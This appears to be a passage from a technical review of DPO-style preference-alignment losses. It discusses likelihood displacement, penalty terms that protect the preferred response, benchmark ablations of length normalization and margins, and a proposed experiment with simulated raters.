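DPO training can lower the winner's probability as long as the loser's falls faster, a problem that *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls likelihood displacement. According to *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), both probabilities tend to approach zero. Switching to IPO doesn't remove the problem because IPO also controls only the ratio of the two probabilities, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out.

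Training can be right to lower the probability of a preferred response. In the first example of the three replies, the blunt reply beats the rude one, but the best policy cuts the blunt reply's probability from 0.40 to 0.21 because the polite reply is even better. The danger is that probability may move to responses nobody has compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses in which the data compare only two. Infinitely many policies minimize the loss because it doesn't determine how likely the third response should be.

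Earlier research links displacement to pairs with similar responses, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) cites work on how updates to the preferred and rejected responses interfere. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* attributes much of the fall in likelihood to a few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, most token log-ratios lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in each response was typically around −10. By itself, a token with a log-ratio of −10 makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model.

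### Three terms that protect the winner

The simplest remedy adds −λ log π(y_w|x), the usual loss for imitating good answers. The original SLiC method also has an imitation component. The added term treats the winner as a demonstration, although the rater said only that it was better than one alternative. A policy trained on this term alone would produce each response in proportion to how often it wins in the data.

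DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts a penalty inside the logistic curve when the winner falls below its reference probability:

−log σ(Δ − βλ·max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π(y_w|x)))).

(The method is often abbreviated DPOP, as is an unrelated one in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, which penalizes the reference model's own preferred answer.) The penalty on changes in a pair's total probability, from *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, is the following, where π̄ is a length-normalized probability:

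λ·(log[(π̄(y_w|x) + π̄(y_l|x)) / (π̄_ref(y_w|x) + π̄_ref(y_l|x))])².

To compare them, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a and b, each one token long, and the reference policy assigns each a probability of one half. Suppose also that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and prefer a to b 73% of the time, and that β = 0.5.

| Loss | Ideal probability of a |
|---|---|
| DPO | 88% |
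| DPO with likelihood term, λ = 0.1 | 85% |
| DPO with likelihood term, λ = 1 | 77% |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 1 | 69% |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 3.5 | 50% |
| DPO with pair-total penalty, any λ | 88% |

The likelihood term is meant to protect winners, but it makes the better response, a, less likely by moving the optimum toward 73%, the share of records that a wins. DPO-Positive moves the optimum further because it penalizes any fall in b's probability in the 27% of records that b wins. Above λ ≈ 3.4, this penalty cancels the majority's preference entirely. The penalty depends on which response won, so the loss fails the timing test.

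DPO-Positive does less harm when the compared responses have tiny probabilities, as they do in real language models. The preferred response can then gain probability from responses outside the data, while both compared responses stay at or above their reference probabilities. In that case the penalty acts as a regularizer, selecting among policies with the same DPO loss. But it still discourages lowering the preferred response's probability below its reference value, even when both responses are poor and should become less likely.

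The pair-total penalty is the same whichever response wins, so it passes the timing test. In the example, the two responses' probabilities always total 1, so the penalty has no effect, but it matters when there are other responses. In the paper's illustration, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the data contain only a preference for B over A. If 73% of raters prefer B and β is 0.5, DPO requires B to be 5.5 times as likely as A but does not determine C's probability. The penalty keeps C at 0.3, which gives B 0.59 and A 0.11.

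This amounts to a guess about C's quality. If A has reward 0 and B has reward 1, the best policy would keep C's probability at 0.3 only if C's reward were about 0.66. It would give C a probability of 0.10 if C were as bad as A and 0.46 if C were as good as B. With no data on C, the guess is a reasonable regularizer. If the data also compare C with the others, DPO no longer needs the guess, and the penalty generally moves the optimum.

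A language model's probabilities always sum to one, so the penalty isn't needed to enforce this. Length normalization also makes the penalty less sensitive to changes in total probability. If two 100-token responses both become 22,000 times less likely, their length-normalized total falls by only about 10%.

In the paper, models were trained on UltraFeedback with each method. The table gives their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and their average change, in percentage points, on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning. N-DPO is the paper's name for length-normalized DPO with the pair-total penalty.

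| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: win rate | Test change | Mistral-7B: win rate | Test change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.8% | – | 18.2% | – |
| DPO | 21.7% | −3.3 | 23.7% | −2.8 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 4.1% | +0.5 | 20.1% | +3.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 15.9% | +1.4 | 18.2% | +0.8 |
| N-DPO | 25.0% | +3.0 | 25.5% | −1.0 |

DPO-Positive left win rates at or below where they started, as one would expect if its penalty held the policy back. The likelihood term hurt the Llama model most, perhaps because that model already wrote better answers than the preferred ones it was trained to imitate. Part of N-DPO's advantage could come from length normalization, although the paper reports that adding the penalty improved on length normalization alone.

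## Do losses with a sound choice model train better policies?

Published benchmarks do not show that losses with a sound choice model train better policies. Dividing by response length, which keeps the Bradley-Terry model of the rater, usually raises scores. But losses that fail the score or timing test have also ranked first in some comparisons, and tuning often matters more than the loss. These comparisons are a weak test of choice models because their training data rarely contain cases where a sound loss and an unsound one would differ.

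### Length normalization in ablations

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for policies trained using losses with and without division by length. RainbowPO, from Zhao and colleagues, combines several fixes.

| Study | Model | Loss | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral-7B base | SimPO | 11.9% | 21.5% |
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | SimPO | 19.1% | 32.1% |
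| Zhao and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 41.9% | 44.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct | RainbowPO | 45.7% | 51.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct | DPO with attention weights | 60.8% | 62.0% |

The effect is largest for SimPO. Without normalization, SimPO's models wrote long, repetitive text and scored below DPO, which reached 15.1% and 26.8% on the same two models. Normalization corrects less in DPO because the reference policy already removes the initial difference in score between long and short responses.

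Zhao and colleagues added length normalization to DPO itself and retuned β. The win rate rose by 2.4 points and answers became about 10% shorter. Removing normalization from the full RainbowPO method lowered the win rate by 6 points, more than removing any other component.

Huang and colleagues found mixed results for normalization. It raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.2 points but lowered the ordinary win rate from 58.3% to 55.7%. It also lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.19 to 6.79 out of 10, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, from 52.1% to 44.6%. If the judge, GPT-4o-mini, favors longer answers, then shorter answers could produce this pattern, since only the length-controlled win rate corrects for length. Worse answers could also explain part of the drop. The test used attention-weighted DPO instead of plain DPO. It also needed a new β, so normalization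 was not the only change.

### Margins and the other components of RainbowPO

Zhao and colleagues tested seven components. They had Llama3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each prompt in UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a training pair. The table shows how much adding each component changed the win rates of DPO and of length-normalized DPO. Each figure averages ordinary and length-controlled win rates from two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-70B. The second column gives the results of the tests from earlier sections.

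| Component | Keeps Bradley-Terry? | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | Yes | +1.8 | – |
| Reference mixing | No | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Contextual scaling | No | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Rejection sampling | Yes | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| Margin | No | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Squared loss (IPO) | No | −1.2 | – |
| Imitation term | No | – | −2.3 |

Rejection sampling changes only which answers enter the data. Contextual scaling multiplies each pair's gap by a factor that depends on how uncertain the reference policy is about the two responses. Because this factor varies from pair to pair, the log-odds around a cycle of three responses generally don't sum to zero. Many of the changes in win rate are small compared with the standard error of a single win rate, which was about 0.8 points with length control and 1.5 without.

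Larger margins lowered DPO's score more, but reference mixing brings a margin back in another form. It blends the real reference policy with an imagined one that favors every winner over its loser by the same amount. If the real reference has weight α, the loss contains α times the usual reference term plus a margin of (1 − α)γ. Richardson and colleagues had already pointed out that no such policy can exist once the data rank three responses to one prompt.

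RainbowPO combines length normalization, reference mixing and contextual scaling, two of which fail a test. It still had the highest length-controlled win rate in the comparison, at 51.7%. SimPO reached 48.4% and DPO 43.7%, both after further tuning.

SimPO's own ablation favored the margin by 4.7 and 1.2 points on the two Mistral models, but two runs of the same method can differ by about this much. In *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) retrained SimPO on both models and tuned its settings. They obtained 17.7% and 29.7%, compared with the 21.5% and 32.1% that Meng and colleagues reported. SimPO's lead over the published DPO scores fell from 6.4 points to 2.6 on the base model, and from 5.3 to 2.9 on the other.

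### Graded human preferences

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* compared margins on HelpSteer3, which grades preferences from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). Every policy received 150 updates. A Skywork reward model then compared its answers on 800 prompts with those of a DPO-trained policy. The table gives win rates against DPO, with 95% intervals in parentheses, and average answer length divided by DPO's. MMPO smooths labels by grade, with a target probability of 90% for the weakest preferences.

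| Loss | Llama-3.2-1B: win rate | Length | Llama-3.1-8B: win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of 1 × grade | 50.6% (47.2–53.9) | 1.09 | 54.8% (51.4–58.2) | 1.00 |
| ODPO, margin of 0.75 × grade | 51.4% (47.9–54.8) | 1.07 | 52.8% (49.4–56.2) | 1.02 |
| MMPO | 49.1% (45.8–52.4) | 0.98 | 45.8% (42.4–49.2) | 1.02 |
| SimPO | 51.2% (47.7–54.8) | 0.93 | 58.9% (55.6–62.4) | 0.97 |
| Margin and learned noise scale | 55.9% (52.4–59.3) | 1.09 | 55.8% (52.4–59.2) | 1.02 |
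| Margin, scale and length normalization | 61.5% (58.1–64.8) | 1.00 | 65.3% (62.0–68.6) | 0.96 |

The first two rows use the same loss with different multipliers, so the difference between them is not evidence about choice models. Neither margin clearly beat DPO with the smaller model, and only the larger margin did with the 8-billion-parameter model. That gain may not require a margin, because in the example of the three replies a margin had exactly the same effect on the policy as a smaller β. The published search grids do not include DPO, which stayed at β = 0.05.

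The last row stands out, and longer answers cannot explain it. Length normalization and the learned scale each added little without the other. With the larger model, the margin alone won 54.8%. Adding normalization with a constant scale raised this to 56.6%, and adding the learned scale without normalization raised it to 55.8%. Adding both normalization and the learned scale raised it by more than ten points. Part of this gain may come from how the researchers fitted the scales. For the 8-billion-parameter policy without normalization, they reused a scale fitted with 1-billion-parameter pilots, while the normalized policy had a scale fitted with pilots of its own size.

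The intervals reflect variation between prompts, not between training runs. For three related methods trained with two seeds, win rates differed by less than a point between seeds. The choice of prompts could matter more. With the same 1-billion-parameter model, γ-PO, an adaptive-margin method from Sun and colleagues, had a win rate against DPO of 47.3% on one set of 400 prompts and 54.6% on the set of 800.

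### When every loss gets the same tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses, tuning each with the same search over at least six values of β and four learning rates. In the main experiments, they first trained the models to imitate UltraChat dialogues and then trained them on UltraFeedback pairs. Four of the losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between two scores. The other four, which the paper calls pointwise, push the winner's score up and the loser's down even when the difference is already large.

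Llama 3.1 8B models trained with the pairwise losses won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, and those trained with the pointwise losses won between 13.5% and 17.3%. Each figure could be off by about 2 points. The four pairwise losses also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 and in a repeat of the experiment with Mistral-7B. There are 70 ways to split eight losses into two groups of four, so the probability of this separation by chance is 1/70, or 0.014. The results were less clear with a 3-billion-parameter model. On a simpler summarization task, models trained with seven of the eight losses won 90–93% of comparisons, and the model trained with the eighth won 87%.

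DPO, IPO and SimPO finished within 2.5 points of one another, though they imply quite different raters. Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise did matter, and it also affects what the scores mean. If the policy can give each response any score, training with ASFT, the simplest pointwise loss, makes each score equal the log-odds that the response wins against a typical opponent in the data. If polite, blunt and rude replies are compared with each other equally often, the polite one wins 81% of its comparisons, so its score is 1.42 and the blunt one's is 0, although the true reward gap between them is 1. If the polite reply were compared only with rude ones, its score would rise to 2, even with the raters' preferences unchanged.

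Gorbatovski and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on model capacity. Pointwise losses use some of that capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down together. Pairwise losses are unaffected by such shifts, which leaves more capacity for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. On very easy tasks the model has enough capacity for both, and on very hard ones it makes little progress with either loss, so the difference appears mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. This fits DPO's derivation, in which these shared shifts cancel.

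Equal tuning also changed how individual methods ranked. IPO scored below DPO in all four settings that Meng and colleagues tested and in the RainbowPO experiments. But in the matched comparison, IPO had the best length-controlled win rate of all eight losses with Mistral-7B. ORPO reached 22.9% after one epoch in the RainbowPO experiments, no better than the model before training. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO matched DPO once they removed its imitation term and applied the loss to a model that had already learned to imitate good answers. Restoring the imitation term at that stage cut ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 24.1% to 13.4%.

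For some methods, β matters more than anything else in the loss. Adding a tuned β to ASFT raised its win rate on summaries by 43 points. With the larger model on HelpSteer3, β-DPO won only 8.7% of comparisons against DPO, and its answers were more than twice as long. The researchers had chosen β-DPO's adaptation setting on the 1-billion-parameter model, and they acknowledge not exhaustively retuning the baselines. Such a poor result is probably due more to β-DPO's settings than to the idea of adjusting β.

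Training time can have a similar effect. In the RainbowPO comparison, SimPO led DPO by 10 points after one epoch, but by less than 5 after both were trained for three epochs and tuned further.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

Rankings depend on how the judge treats length. On the Mistral base model, the new loss from Li and colleagues beat their SimPO run 20.9% to 17.7% with length control but lost 14.9% to 16.5% without it. Its answers were a quarter shorter than SimPO's. Meng and colleagues found the reverse pattern with CPO. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO beat SimPO 22.6% to 21.0% on Arena-Hard, which has no length penalty, but trailed by 8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's.

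Changing the judge and the questions can also reverse a ranking. On HelpSteer3, the Skywork reward model scored SimPO's answers higher than DPO's 58.9% of the time. When GPT-4.1 judged the same two policies against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval, DPO had the higher length-controlled win rate, 16.4% to SimPO's 15.3%.

Benchmark win rates also differ from the training objective because they don't penalize moving away from the reference policy. A patch can therefore raise the win rate just by weakening the KL penalty, even if it describes raters' choices inaccurately. Meng and colleagues found that a smaller β could improve results for the Mistral base model despite a higher KL divergence, and suggested that staying close to a weak reference policy may not help. Length normalization makes gains hard to interpret for the same reason, since it also changes the KL penalty. For HelpSteer3, the researchers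 multiplied a β of 0.05 by the median response length of 364.5 tokens to get a normalized β of about 18.2, which matches the original penalty only at that length.

Most conflicts between a loss and its choice model don't show up in the data. A loss that fails the score test gives contradictory gaps for three responses to the same prompt, but the RainbowPO data contain only two responses per prompt. In HelpSteer3, 22,112 of the 22,756 training prompts have one distinct pair, and only one prompt has comparisons that form a cycle among different responses. A loss with contradictory log-odds can therefore fit nearly every pair in such data.

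Many of the labels are also deterministic. In the RainbowPO data, the winner is always the answer that a reward model scores highest, so repeating the comparison would give the same result, however small the difference in score. Bradley-Terry describes such labels badly, so there is no particular reason to expect a loss derived from it to train better policies.

*Limite 1B*, the report on a small mathematical model released in 2026, describes preference training in which nobody judges the responses. In the mathematics dataset, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote each preferred solution and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The developers trained with length-normalized DPO for one epoch (140 updates of 128 pairs each), with β = 5 and a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. They normalized to remove length bias from the reward gap, a reason that does not depend on how raters choose.

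With answers limited to about 64,000 tokens, this stage raised accuracy on three of seven mathematics tests and lowered it on four. Accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.5% on the 2025 AIME, a school competition, and fell from 57.2% to 52.3% on the harder BeyondAIME. The reported stages do not include ordinary DPO, so these results do not show whether length normalization caused the changes. Later reinforcement learning more than reversed the drops in accuracy.

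### An experiment with known raters

Simulated raters would allow a direct test. The experimenter would give each prompt a small, fixed set of at least three responses and assign each response a known reward. The simulator would compute the exact choice rate for every pair, which removes sampling noise. Because the set is small, the experimenter could also calculate the policy each loss should produce and compare it with the policy that training produces.

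The example should use unevenly spaced rewards. When the three replies have rewards of 1, 0 and −1, any symmetric loss only stretches or shrinks all the gaps by the same factor, and a different β can hide that. Suppose instead that the rewards are 3, 0.5 and 0, and that Bradley-Terry raters compare the three pairs equally often. The table gives the gaps that three losses fit.

| Loss | First gap | Second gap | Ratio |
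|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.50 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Margin, γ = 1 | 3.31 | 0.85 | 3.9 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.35 | 4.5 |

β affects how far the policy moves for a given gap but not the ratio, so a ratio of 3.9 would identify the margin's effect at any β. Length-normalized DPO would also fit gaps of 2.50 and 0.50 in its own scores, but the policy's probabilities would depend on the lengths the experimenter gave the responses. The same experiment can therefore distinguish a fix that models raters incorrectly from one that changes what the policy maximizes.

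A second stage would vary the raters. Some would follow Bradley-Terry, some would have a tenth of their labels flipped, and some would declare ties. A separate policy would be trained with each loss on data from each kind of rater, with β chosen so that all the policies end equally far from the reference in KL divergence. If a sound choice model matters in practice, the best loss should change with the rater. The final stage would repeat the test with a language model that generates its own responses, because shared parameters and limited data could outweigh the differences in the table.

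Researchers have already run parts of this experiment. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, whether DPO or a noise correction did better depended on whether labels were flipped. *Sign-SZPO* varied the link function, and Shirali and colleagues varied raters' preferences about length. The same method would work for margins and length normalization, and the version with fixed responses needs very little computing.
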